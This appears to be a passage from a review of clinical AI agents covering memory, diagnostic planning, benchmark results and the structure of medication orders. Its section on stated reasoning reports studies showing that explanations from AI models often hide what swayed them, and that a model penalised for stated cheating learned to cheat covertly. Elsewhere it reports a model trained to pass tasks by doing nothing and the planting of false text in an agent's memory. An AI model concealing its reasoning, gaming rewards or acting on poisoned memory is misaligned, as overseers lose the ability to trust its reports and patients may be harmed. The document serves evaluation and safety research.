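The size of an entry matters too. In *MedMemoryBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems on simulated consultations and found that medium-sized entries worked best. Large entries were harder to retrieve precisely, while small fragments lost their context. It would be dangerous, for instance, to store "stop potassium tablets" and "until the next kidney test" in separate entries.

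When new information arrives, the agent must decide whether it replaces the old. A new blood pressure drug may replace the previous one, or the patient may need both. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes STAM, a memory that keeps current and past entries in separate stores. STAM splits each note into single statements and links them by relations such as "treatment for" and "monitoring for". A language model then judges which older statements still hold. STAM moves the others to the store of past entries, with a reason and a link to any newer entry.

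On five of Wang and colleagues' simulated patients, STAM recognised 53.9% of the cases in which one entry had replaced another, against 28.6% for a fixed rule. It also wrongly archived fewer entries (7.6% against 17.6%), but it still missed nearly half of the replacements. The model that did the updating had only 1.7 billion parameters, and Haghifam and colleagues did not test whether a larger one would do better.

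### Stale and missed entries

A search by similarity may return an outdated result, because "potassium 3.1 on Monday" and "potassium 3.7 on Tuesday" are almost equally similar to a question about the latest potassium level. *PACMI* (2026) likewise points out that in general-purpose agents, an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to the question.

Chan and colleagues measured how often this happens in long records. They selected 91 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. Each patient had at least eight admissions and, on average, 2,125 laboratory measurements. They wrote 188 multiple-choice questions and compared eight ways of supplying the records to the same language model. Outdated evidence was the most common type of error in seven of the eight systems, accounting for 54% to 80% of their errors. One of the three systems that gave the old clotting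 time had received the full record, which included the correct value.

In a further test, the researchers added eight old laboratory values and 40 facts from unrelated specialties to each record, then 20 old values and 100 unrelated facts. Accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20.8% with ordinary retrieval and from 41.7% to 33.3% with the full record. It stayed at 70.8% with MedCache, their own system, which gives every fact a period of validity. Because the old values and unrelated facts increased together, the test cannot show which reduced accuracy more.

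A search can also miss the entry that matters. Wang and colleagues consider retrieval the main bottleneck, and Haghifam and colleagues' results support this view. GPT-5 scored 52.9% on the simulated consultations when it received STAM's usual selection of entries, and 63.8% when it received every entry in the store, about the same as with the original conversations (63.2%). Most of the missing information was therefore in the store, but the search had not retrieved it.

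A missed entry would matter less if the model declined to answer when it lacked the information. Wang and colleagues tested 12 memory systems and found that 60% to 92% of wrong answers, depending on the system, were confident answers rather than refusals. A search could therefore miss a patient's stored allergy, and the answer could give no sign that it was missing.

Finding the right entry in memory isn't always enough. *STALE* (2026) tested general-purpose assistants on 400 scenarios in which new information implicitly contradicted something in memory. Even when models recognised that a memory was outdated, they did not always act on the new information, and they were easily misled by questions worded as if the old information were still true. For example, if a clinician asks "how much potassium should we give for the low level?", an assistant may recommend a dose even though the level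 is no longer low. *STALE* did not test whether clinical agents are equally susceptible.

### Summaries and deletions

Burst red cells in a blood sample raise the potassium reading, so a laboratory might report "5.6, damaged sample, please repeat". If an agent's summary includes only "high potassium", the agent may later withhold potassium replacement from a patient who needs it.

There is little evidence on how often summaries cause such errors. One system in Chan and colleagues' comparison kept a patient's most recent facts and a single summary of everything earlier. Invented information made up 11.4% of its errors, compared with 3.8% with the full record, or roughly eight answers compared with two. Another system, which passed on up to 20 selected entries and no summary, had a similar share (11.7%). Losing the surrounding text may therefore matter more than summarising itself.

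Deleting old entries keeps the store small, but many questions depend on them. When Haghifam and colleagues withheld the history store from GPT-5, its score on questions about real hospital admissions fell from 85.3 to 53.5 out of 100, though its scores on two other tests rose slightly. STAM permanently deletes an entry only after a separate check, which removed 2.3% of entries in one test. According to the researchers' labels, 92.9% of the deleted entries were safe to forget, but the check also deleted 0.3% of the entries that the agent should always keep. Even that rate would be too high for entries such as a penicillin allergy. A language model assigned the labels, not a clinician, so the true figures could be better or worse.

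### The wrong patient or machine

Chan and colleagues also mixed other patients' documents into the record. On LongHealth, a set of questions about long synthetic patient cases, accuracy with the full text fell from 82.3% to 24.7%. When software first removed every document with a different patient identifier, accuracy barely changed (82.5% without the added documents, 82.0% with them).

The filter depends on the identifier being right, and it doesn't exclude information about other people from the patient's own file. People often ask a health assistant about their parents or children. Wang and colleagues simulated this by adding about 200 conversations, some about relatives and others about general health questions, to the roughly 100 that each patient already had. With GPT-5.1, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 41.6% for Letta, the best of the memory systems, and from 44.8% to 29.3% for another,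 A-Mem. It fell from 51.6% to 38.8% when the model received the raw conversations, though these were probably too long to fit in its context window, so the extra ones may have pushed out relevant ones. Some of the researchers work for Ant Group, which runs a health agent with tens of millions of users, and they report similar trouble in practice.

An accurate memory entry about one machine may not apply to another. For example, a repair that worked on one vehicle may be wrong for another with different firmware. Nowaczyk advises storing the firmware version and configuration with each past case and retrieving it only for compatible machines. He gives no measurements of how much this helps.

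### Whether memory improves the answers

The alternative to a memory system is to give the model as much of the original record as will fit. Haghifam and colleagues compared the two approaches on four tests, using a small model (Qwen3-4B) and GPT-5. The scores are out of 100, but the tests use different scoring methods, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Test | Small model, record | Small model, STAM | GPT-5, record | GPT-5, STAM |
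|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations (MedMemoryBench) | 30.5 | 37.4 | 63.2 | 52.9 |
| Simulated dialogues based on real records (MedLoCoMo) | 37.4 | 35.7 | 42.5 | 36.9 |
| Structured hospital records (MIMIC-QA) | 43.8 | 52.6 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| Clinical notes (ClinicalBench) | 51.0 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 49.0 |

The small model gained on two of the four tests. GPT-5 did better with the original record on three, and its small gain on the fourth was not statistically significant. GPT-5 got these results even though the full consultations were too long for it on 329 of the 496 questions, so it often had to work without the oldest ones.

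Chan and colleagues report larger gains. On their questions, the model scored 70.5% with the full record and 93.6% with MedCache, which used less than a third as much text. But another system that gave the model the full record and had it re-examine its first answer scored 91.5%, about four questions fewer than MedCache. On LongHealth, MedCache scored 44.0%, compared with 82.5% for the full text of the right patient's notes. Memory seems most useful when the record is too long, too expensive to process each time, or full of old values. When a capable model can read the whole source, giving it only a selection may well make its answers worse.

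### Remedies and their costs

Nowaczyk recommends that every entry carry its source, a timestamp and a content hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text). In the potassium example, the entry needed the time of the blood draw as well as the time of writing, and the search had to sort by the time of the draw. These labels take up storage and space in the working context, and they help only if something checks them.

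An expiry date lets software check whether a stored fact is still current. A potassium value might expire after a few hours and a weight after a week or two, while an allergy should stay until a clinician removes it. When Chan and colleagues removed the validity periods from MedCache, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 84.0% overall, and from 93.5% to 71.7% on questions that combined values from different times. But someone has to choose a period for each kind of fact. A period that is too long lets stale values through, and one that is too short removes information the agent needs.

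For facts that change quickly, the safest rule is for the agent to read the source again before acting and use its memory only to decide where to look. In the potassium task, rereading takes one GET request and one of the eight rounds, which matters much less than a wrong dose. Rereading isn't possible when the server is down or when the source was a conversation, such as one in which a patient mentioned having stopped the tablets.

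Keeping a separate store for each patient prevents most mix-ups and protects privacy, but it also stops the agent from learning from similar cases. Learning from similar cases is much of the reason for giving a fleet-monitoring agent a memory, so its designer could let it search other vehicles' cases for ideas but take current readings only from the vehicle in question.

None of these measures automatically corrects conclusions that the agent has already drawn from a wrong entry. *PACMI* describes a method that follows the links from a corrected entry and marks every entry that depends on it. The benchmark supplied the links in its tests, but a hospital's agent would have to record them itself as it worked, and any link it missed would leave a wrong conclusion in place.

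Maintaining a memory takes computing time. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, some systems took more than five times as long to build their memory as plain retrieval did, and several of the slower ones performed no better. People can also deliberately corrupt an agent's memory by planting false text for it to save, so Nowaczyk would let only approved processes write to the long-term store.

*MemAudit* (2026), a study of general-purpose agents, found that success on the immediate task does not reveal memory faults, so ordinary testing can easily miss them. A hospital could test for them by changing a value in a simulated chart after the agent has saved it, then asking the agent for an order the next day. To trace a failure, the hospital would also need a record of every change to the agent's memory. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues,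 2026) lists such a record among the requirements for accountability. An investigator could use it to find, for example, that a six o'clock summary had recorded Monday's potassium result as Tuesday's.

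## Reasoning, planning and the explanations a system gives

An agent with accurate readings and an up-to-date memory still has to work out what they mean and what to do next. The hospital gives the potassium agent its dosing rule, but many clinical requests are vaguer and leave the agent to choose the steps.

### From a goal to a plan

Dinc and Ardic use the request "Evaluate this patient for acute coronary syndrome" as an example. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, and it includes heart attacks. The request names no tests or cut-offs, so the agent has to decide which tests to order, in what sequence, and how to interpret them. A more advanced planner also prepares a response to each possible result.

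In their hypothetical case, a 72-year-old has chest pain, an inconclusive electrocardiogram (ECG) and a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The agent considers acute coronary syndrome, a blood clot in the lungs and a tear in the wall of the aorta. It looks up guidelines and recent results, notes what is missing, such as the patient's cardiac history, and writes an assessment with its confidence in each diagnosis. Part of the plan might then look like this:

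| Step | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the pain and compare blood pressure in both arms | Tearing pain in the back, or a large difference between the arms | Scan the aorta before giving a blood thinner |
| Repeat the ECG | Clear signs of a blocked artery | Call the team that reopens arteries, without waiting for more blood tests |
| Repeat the troponin test after a few hours | Rising or falling | Recent damage, so a heart attack is more likely |
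| Repeat the troponin test after a few hours | High but steady | Look for other causes, such as chronic kidney disease |

The order matters. Doctors usually give blood thinners for a heart attack, but these can kill a patient whose aorta is torn.

An agent may diagnose a heart attack as soon as it finds raised troponin and never check the aorta, an error clinicians call premature closure. Dinc and Ardic list it among the main risks, along with anchoring, which means keeping a first idea despite later evidence against it. An agent may also apply the wrong cut-off, because laboratories use different troponin tests with different upper limits. Troponin takes a few hours to rise, so an agent that leaves out the second troponin test may send home a patient whose heart attack had only just begun.

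A sound plan can also become wrong when new evidence arrives. If a scan shows a torn aorta and the next step is a blood thinner, the agent has to change the plan. Similarly, if the detailed temperature maps suggest a faulty sensor, the vehicle agent should drop its plan to reduce the vehicle's power.

### The treatment threshold

Tests rarely settle a diagnosis completely, so an agent also needs a rule for when to act. Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published one in 1975. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, B the benefit of treating a sick patient and H the harm of treating a healthy one. On average, treatment gains pB and loses (1 − p)H, so it does more good than harm when

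pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H / (H + B).

If H is 1 and B is 4, the threshold is 0.2. Suppose the agent estimates the probability of disease at 0.3. It calculates that treatment brings an average gain of 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, so it treats. But if the true probability is 0.15, the average gain is 0.15 × 4 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.25, and the agent should not have treated. Among 100 such patients, 15 would gain 4 units each and 85 would lose 1 unit each, a net loss of 25 units.

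A reviewer who checked only the agent's logic and arithmetic would find nothing wrong. To find the error, the hospital would need to check calibration by collecting the outcomes of many patients who received the same estimate and seeing whether about 30% of them had the disease.

The threshold can be wrong too. A blood thinner is more dangerous for a patient with a recent bleed. If this raises H to 4, the threshold becomes 0.5. An agent that correctly estimates the probability at 0.3 but keeps the usual threshold of 0.2 will treat a patient it should not treat.

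Ordering a test first can make a poor estimate harmless. Take a test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive in 5% of healthy patients:

| Probability of disease | Agent's estimate | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| After a positive result | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| After a negative result | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With either starting figure, a positive test result moves the estimate well above 0.2 and a negative result moves it well below, so the agent makes the right choice despite its bad first estimate. For the same 100 patients, the net loss of 25 becomes a net gain of about 50, before counting the cost and risk of the test. The choice of steps can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the first estimate, provided the patient can wait for the result. In 1980, Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule to cover when a test is worth doing.

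### Step-by-step diagnosis

Most medical exams for language models give all the findings at once, so they can't show whether a model would have asked for the right ones. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The agent starts with a few sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. A second language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the agent asks for it. If the agent orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the second model makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" had revealed which tests were irrelevant.

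The researchers also built MAI-DxO, in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for consistency. The researchers compared MAI-DxO with OpenAI's o3 model on its own and with 21 physicians.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
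|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 as a panel, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The single panel mainly reduced the number of tests o3 ordered. The gain in o3's accuracy was not statistically significant, although weaker models improved considerably. Nori and colleagues read cases where the two versions of o3 disagreed and found that o3 alone often stuck to its first impression. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital from the first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for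 $795. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such anchoring happens.

The comparison with physicians favors the models. The physicians were generalists working on cases that the journal had chosen for their difficulty, and they could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. They also saw only the 56 most recent cases, whereas the models' scores cover all 304.

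A bigger problem for anyone who wants to use such an agent is that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues point out that they could not measure false positives. An agent that overestimated the probability of serious disease, like the one in the threshold example, might score very well on this benchmark and then treat many healthy people in an ordinary clinic.

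A panel may not be the best way to plan. In *CDPR* (2026), a method for training models to weigh the cost of tests, a single trained model did better on average than several models deliberating over each step. Deliberation also raised costs, because the models reviewed the case again in each round and tended to add confirmatory tests. Microsoft's panel may have avoided this by assigning one role to question expensive tests. But ordering fewer tests can also mean fewer correct diagnoses. On the hardest dataset, CDPR's small model got 30.1% of diagnoses right, while a larger model that ordered more tests got 34.2%.

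Prospective studies, which enrol patients before anyone knows how their cases will turn out, are still rare. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested a system called AMIE with patients who brought urgent concerns to an academic primary care practice. AMIE took their histories by text chat and suggested possible diagnoses. Its lists of diagnoses and management plans were similar in overall quality to those of the primary care physicians, and its accuracy was high even against final diagnoses established by later tests. The study is better evidence about ordinary patients than any set of journal cases. However, AMIE had no access to medical records, so the study tested its questions and conclusions but not its ability to carry out a plan in a hospital's systems. The researchers call for larger comparative studies.

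### Carrying a case through the patient record

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, May 2026) tests that ability with 100 tasks adapted from real consultations in which a primary care doctor had sent a question to a specialist. The agent has to search the patient's record, interpret what it finds, place orders and write a note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. Unlike in MedAgentBench, the orders reach the record, and the graders check it afterwards. The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, and the agent has to pass every checkpoint in a task to complete it.

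Liu and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. These are some of the results:

| Model | Tasks completed, average run | Tasks completed in all three runs | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% | 35.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 1% | 16.7 |

A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and tasks average 6.7 checkpoints. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 46% of tasks. GPT-5.5 may therefore get most steps right and still fail more than half the cases. A doctor who received its work would have to find the missing or faulty step.

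Averaged across the models, half of all failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning. Placing orders and writing notes each accounted for a little under a fifth, and retrieving data for about an eighth. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. They may be right, but the shares depend partly on how many checkpoints there are of each type. In one of their published tasks, three of the six checkpoints test reasoning, so about half the failures of an agent that failed at random would be in reasoning.

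Liu and colleagues examined individual failures by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found few outright wrong conclusions. More often, the agent took the right general approach but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When an order was missing, the agent had usually written the correct action in its note but never placed the order. A clinician who read only the note would think the order had been placed.

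The published trajectory of Claude Opus 4.6 on one task contains both an omission and a wrong conclusion. The patient is a 69-year-old woman who takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day because her body makes too little cortisol. She reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure. Her adrenal glands lack the normal signal from the pituitary gland (secondary adrenal insufficiency), but they still make aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and potassium. In the primary form, the glands themselves fail and aldosterone usually falls too.

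The agent retrieved the relevant records and found a high level of renin, which often accompanies the primary form. It concluded that she had the primary form and recommended fludrocortisone, a substitute for aldosterone. She didn't need this drug, which can raise blood pressure and lower potassium, and one of her blood pressure readings was already 164/86. Evidence against the conclusion was available. The same laboratory results showed an aldosterone level of 37 ng/dL, which is not low, and she was taking valsartan, which can raise renin by itself. The agent had searched for a pituitary diagnosis and found none, but the chart listed her condition only as "unspecified", so the empty result proved little. It also wrote that she urgently needed a cardiology referral but never placed one. According to Liu and colleagues, it passed two of the six checkpoints.

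Success rates on these tasks also depend on the software around the model. Tang and Wang (2026) ran the same 100 tasks in *MedHarnessBench*, a separate study published in October 2026. GPT-5.5's estimated chance of succeeding at least once in three runs was 38.0%, compared with 57.4% in the original study. Both studies used the same measure and allowed up to 100 rounds or actions, so the gap must come from other differences in set-up or grading, or from chance.

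Tang and Wang then added software that tracks the agent's progress, helps it gather evidence and checks its actions. This raised GPT-5.5's figure to 45.0%. On a sample of 20 of the tasks, the same software appeared to raise it from 31.0% to 72.0%. That is a gain of 8.2 tasks out of 20, more than the gain of 7 on all 100, so the small sample probably exaggerates the benefit. Across eight models and three benchmarks, the software improved this measure in 19 of 24 comparisons. It probably does help, but it leaves most of the hard cases unsolved.

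### Following a doctor's requests

Doctors usually ask for one result, then another, and then something like "given all this, what next?", rather than writing out a complete task. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, June 2026) presents PhysAssistBench, a benchmark of 324 sessions, each with four such requests, built from real hospital records. The agent can search the record, place orders and question a simulated patient. A language model grades each answer against a list of criteria, and its grades matched those of trained human annotators on 95% of the items they checked.

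Du and colleagues tested 14 models in English and Chinese. A session passes if the agent meets at least 60% of the criteria on each of the four requests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 23.5% of sessions in English and 26.9% in Chinese. It passed 67.7% of individual requests in English. If its failures were independent, it would pass all four requests about 21% of the time, which is close to its actual session score. With the pass mark at 75% of the criteria, it passed only 8.0% of sessions in English and 9.0% in Chinese.

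Agents scored highest on looking up a single fact, averaging 82.6%. They averaged 76.1% on placing orders and making updates, 54.9% on clinical reasoning, and 47.5% on gathering information from several sources. Scores were 26.4 points lower on average when the agent had to question the patient than when it needed only the record. The simulated patient's answers were fixed in advance, so real patients, who may forget things or misunderstand the question, would probably be harder to question.

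The wording of the request had a smaller effect. Du and colleagues compared the original requests with fully explicit versions for eight of the models. Scores fell by 5.3 points on average when the doctor used a phrase such as "given all this" to refer to everything so far, because the agent had to reconstruct the patient's situation before it could plan.

The low score for gathering information does not necessarily contradict PhysicianBench, where few of the failed checkpoints involved retrieving data, because the two benchmarks measure different things. PhysicianBench reports the share of failures of each type, while PhysAssistBench reports how well the models did on each type of request. Gathering information in PhysAssistBench also includes deciding what to ask the patient. An agent may be good at searching a chart for items it has already identified as necessary but much worse at recognizing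 when it should ask a question.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues list the opacity of reasoning among the fundamental risks of agentic systems, because people mostly can't observe how an agent breaks down a goal, ranks its options and reaches a decision. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a reviewer would naturally read it to find out why an agent ordered the wrong drug. But this text is another output of the same model, and the model may have reached its decision in a different way.

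An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the decision, which is different from being correct about the patient. In some of the PhysicianBench runs, Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted the chart, for instance by claiming that a patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine that the chart listed. Anyone with the chart can catch that error. An unfaithful explanation can be harder to catch because every line in it may be true. Suppose the potassium agent orders 40 mEq because yesterday's order was for 40, and then writes out the subtraction correctly. The dose and the arithmetic are right, but the agent may order 40 again tomorrow, when the level is different.

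Researchers usually test for faithfulness by planting a hint. They ask the model a question without the hint, then ask again with, say, a note that a senior colleague favours a different answer. If the model switches to the colleague's answer, the note very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions the note. If the hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the explanations mention it, the faithfulness score is 25%. Since models sometimes change their answers by chance, careful researchers also estimate how many answers would have changed without the hint.

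A second method is to change a fact in the case, such as a laboratory value or the patient's sex, and compare the effect on the answer with the reasons the model gives. Researchers can also edit the reasoning, by cutting it short or inserting an error, and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that part of the text.

Early tests of whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers gave poor results. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tried to sway models in two ways. Some prompts began with example questions in which the right answer was always option A, and others included a user's guess at the answer. Wrong guesses lowered accuracy more, by about 36 percentage points for one model on a set of reasoning tasks. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned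 what had swayed the model.

Newer models, trained to reason at length before answering, did better but still left out most hints. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking explanation should not reassure a reader.

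There is less evidence from medicine. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (2025), Moll and colleagues tested explanations of chest X-rays by planting cues in the image or the accompanying text. Accurate answers could come with poor explanations. Even when an explanation mentioned the planted cue, the rest of it might not be based on the image. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did. In an extreme case, models tested by Asadi and colleagues described medical images that nobody had attached, so the findings they described could not be the reason for a diagnosis.

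A more capable model's reasoning is not necessarily easier to monitor. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports reduced monitorability of the model's reasoning, so a reader can tell less from it about what the model is doing. A hospital that relies on one model's reasoning logs would have to test the logs again after moving to a newer model.

### Why stated reasoning is still worth reading

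Most of the hint tests use multiple-choice questions, in which a model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but in a long clinical task it may need the text to keep track of its work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that reasoning can be highly informative even when it fails the usual tests. When its researchers used hints so complex that the model had to work through them in writing, the reasoning almost always showed that the model had used them. Similarly, if a model reaches a wrong dose through several steps of calculation, the error may be visible in the text.

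An explanation that mentions an improper influence is also much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. Suppose a colleague's note sways the answer in 20% of cases, and the explanation mentions it in a quarter of those and never otherwise. When the explanation mentions the note, the reviewer knows that it mattered. When it doesn't, the probability that the note swayed the answer falls only from 20% to

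0.15 / (0.15 + 0.80) ≈ 16%.

Reading the explanation thus catches some of the cases at little cost, but an explanation with no sign of trouble hardly clears the agent.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether reading an agent's reasoning helps a checker catch misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers had one model look for cheating by another on programming tasks. It caught much more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it could see only its actions. In another experiment, showing an agent's reasoning to a checker did not improve detection overall. The OpenAI researchers also found that penalising a model for stating an intention to cheat could teach it to cheat without saying so. A hospital that trained its agent to produce explanations reviewers liked would run a similar risk.

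In the adrenal case, the agent wrote, incorrectly, that the patient had the primary form of the disease. An endocrinologist who knew her could have corrected this before anyone prescribed fludrocortisone. This check works whether or not the text faithfully describes what happened inside the model, because the reviewer only has to compare the text with the patient's actual condition.

A hospital can also test a stated reason directly. If the potassium agent orders 40 mEq and cites the result of 3.1 as its reason, someone can change that value to 3.4 in a copy of the chart and run the agent again. The order should fall to 10 mEq. If it stays at 40, something other than the stated result is setting the dose.

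## Actions, and the checks placed before them

After the potassium agent works out that the patient needs 40 mEq, it still has to write that decision as a request the record system will accept, and a mistake in one field can make all the earlier correct work useless.

### From decision to order

FHIR represents a medication order as a structured document called a MedicationRequest. As Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, the documents in a patient's record point to one another. The order points to the patient, and it either contains the drug's details or points to another document that does. The agent writes the order and sends it to an address on the record server. Six things have to be right:

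| Part of the order | In the potassium example | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | The record number of the patient whose level is 3.1 | Someone else receives potassium |
| Drug code | 40032-917-01, the benchmark's code for oral potassium | The patient receives another drug, or the order fails |
| Dose | 40 | The patient receives too much or too little |
| Unit | mEq | 40 mg of potassium chloride is only about 0.5 mEq |
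| Route | By mouth | 40 mEq injected quickly into a vein can stop the heart |
| Destination | The server's address for medication requests | The server refuses the order and the patient receives nothing |

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, tested the effect of a wrong address by sending one service request (the FHIR document for tests and referrals) to two addresses on the server that MedAgentBench uses. The server returned "201 Created" and stored the request when it went to the address for service requests, but returned "400 Bad Request" and stored nothing when it went to the server's general address.

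The server's acceptance of an order is weak evidence that the order is right for the patient. FHIR doesn't require a medication request to include a dose. Hospitals also adapt the format, so an order that works in one hospital may fail in another.

Drug and procedure codes are a particular problem because a model can't work them out from the patient's condition. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, an audit of MedAgentBench, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0% on two types of task that required exact codes missing from the instructions. People can get codes wrong too. Mantravadi and colleagues give 306181000000106 as the code for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, but the runs that Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded label it as a referral to orthopaedic surgery. Presumably one of these is a mistake, and a program that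 checked only whether the code was valid would not detect it.

A command to a machine has similar parts. To limit an overheating vehicle's power, the agent has to specify the vehicle, the setting, the new value and its unit, the duration, and the controller that should receive the command. If the motor's full power is 200 kW, a limit of 60% allows 120 kW, but a controller that reads the 60 as kilowatts will allow only 60 kW.

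### What can be undone

Nowaczyk recommends that every critical action be reversible or have a compensating step, and that a verifier approve any irreversible command first. His vehicle agent is allowed to limit a vehicle's power because an operator can restore full power later.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on timing. The hospital can cancel the potassium order until the patient swallows the tablets. After that it can only compensate, for instance by repeating the blood test early. Restoring a setting doesn't undo what happened in the meantime, such as a collision after a vehicle lost power on a fast road. Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects, such as when a patient with very low potassium waits hours for treatment.

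Agents can make mistakes when cancelling medication orders. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues asked an agent to find duplicate orders for the blood thinner heparin and stop the older one. The agent did not recognise that it could do this by submitting a request for the same drug with the status "canceled" or "completed". In another task, it had to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. It cancelled one order for the anti-nausea drug ondansetron but missed another that named the drug only in free text, without a code.

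### MedAgentBench and its scores

MedAgentBench has ten types of task, with 30 tasks of each. Five types can involve writing to the patient's record: entering a blood pressure, making a referral, and ordering magnesium, potassium or a repeat diabetes test if the patient's results show it is needed. The other five types only involve looking up information.

The benchmark's main limitation, as in the potassium example, is that it confirms orders without carrying them out. The agents that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested wrote 189 service requests, and the server stored none of them. An agent that sends an order to the wrong address receives a success message and has no reason to try again. A real server would have returned an error, which a good agent might have used to correct itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the benchmark could return such errors without restarting the server,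 since a refused order leaves nothing to reset.

The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues then raised the score to 91.0% with GPT-4.1, mostly by changing the software around the model. The original agent had to write out each web request and often made syntax errors. In the new version, it fills in named fields and a tool builds the request. The researchers also added a calculator, examples of correctly formatted answers, and instructions to plan first and check every condition before acting.

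With a memory of past mistakes, the agent scored 98.0%, but this may overstate the improvement. The agent wrote its memories after seeing the correct responses to tasks it had failed, and its instructions told it to consider what the grading program tested, so it may have learned the benchmark's conventions as well as better medicine. For example, one memory was about what to do when a patient has no previous diabetes test, which the original instruction doesn't specify. The researchers also excluded the failed tasks they used to create memories from the test, so part of the gain may come from leaving out hard cases.

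The agent's score of 88.67% on 300 new tasks, without memory, is a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work, because the researcher who ran the test had not seen the tasks and did not adjust the agent for them. But many of the new tasks were easy to pass by accident. Mantravadi and colleagues ran a program that finished every task immediately without reading or ordering anything, and it passed 41.7% of the 600 old and new tasks because many patients needed no treatment. An agent that passed all of those and scored 90% on the full set would have passed only about 83% of the other tasks.

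This affects training as well as testing. When Mantravadi and colleagues rewarded a small model for passing the tasks, it learned within 200 training steps to do nothing and then failed every task that required an action.

The researchers also found faults in the graders. One used the current date to decide whether a scan was overdue, so it marked some patients as needing a scan only because the test ran in a later year. The graders for three task types, including potassium orders, required formats that the instructions did not mention. The researchers corrected these faults and removed most of the tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, which left 508 tasks.

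Scores in 2026 depend heavily on which version researchers use. In July, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026, *Cura 1T*) tested models on MedAgentBench with a running record server. They work for the company that developed Cura 1T, which scored highest in their comparison.

| Model | MedAgentBench, in the Cura 1T study | Corrected version, all tasks | Corrected version, something to do | Corrected version, nothing to do |
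|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cura 1T | 94.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 78.1% | 76.5% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 74.2% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| A program that does nothing | not tested | 8.9% | 0% | 100% |

The top two models differ by about one task out of 300, much less than the gap between the two versions of the benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom acted when they should have done nothing, but they failed almost a quarter of the tasks that called for an action or an answer.

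The interface between the model and the record matters just as much. In the corrected version, Claude 4.6 scored 27.6%, mainly because the test software rejected 443 of its responses for their format. GPT-5.5 passed only about 16% of the training tasks when Mantravadi and colleagues ran it through a different set of tools for the same record. A hospital would learn little from a published score unless it planned to use the same interface.

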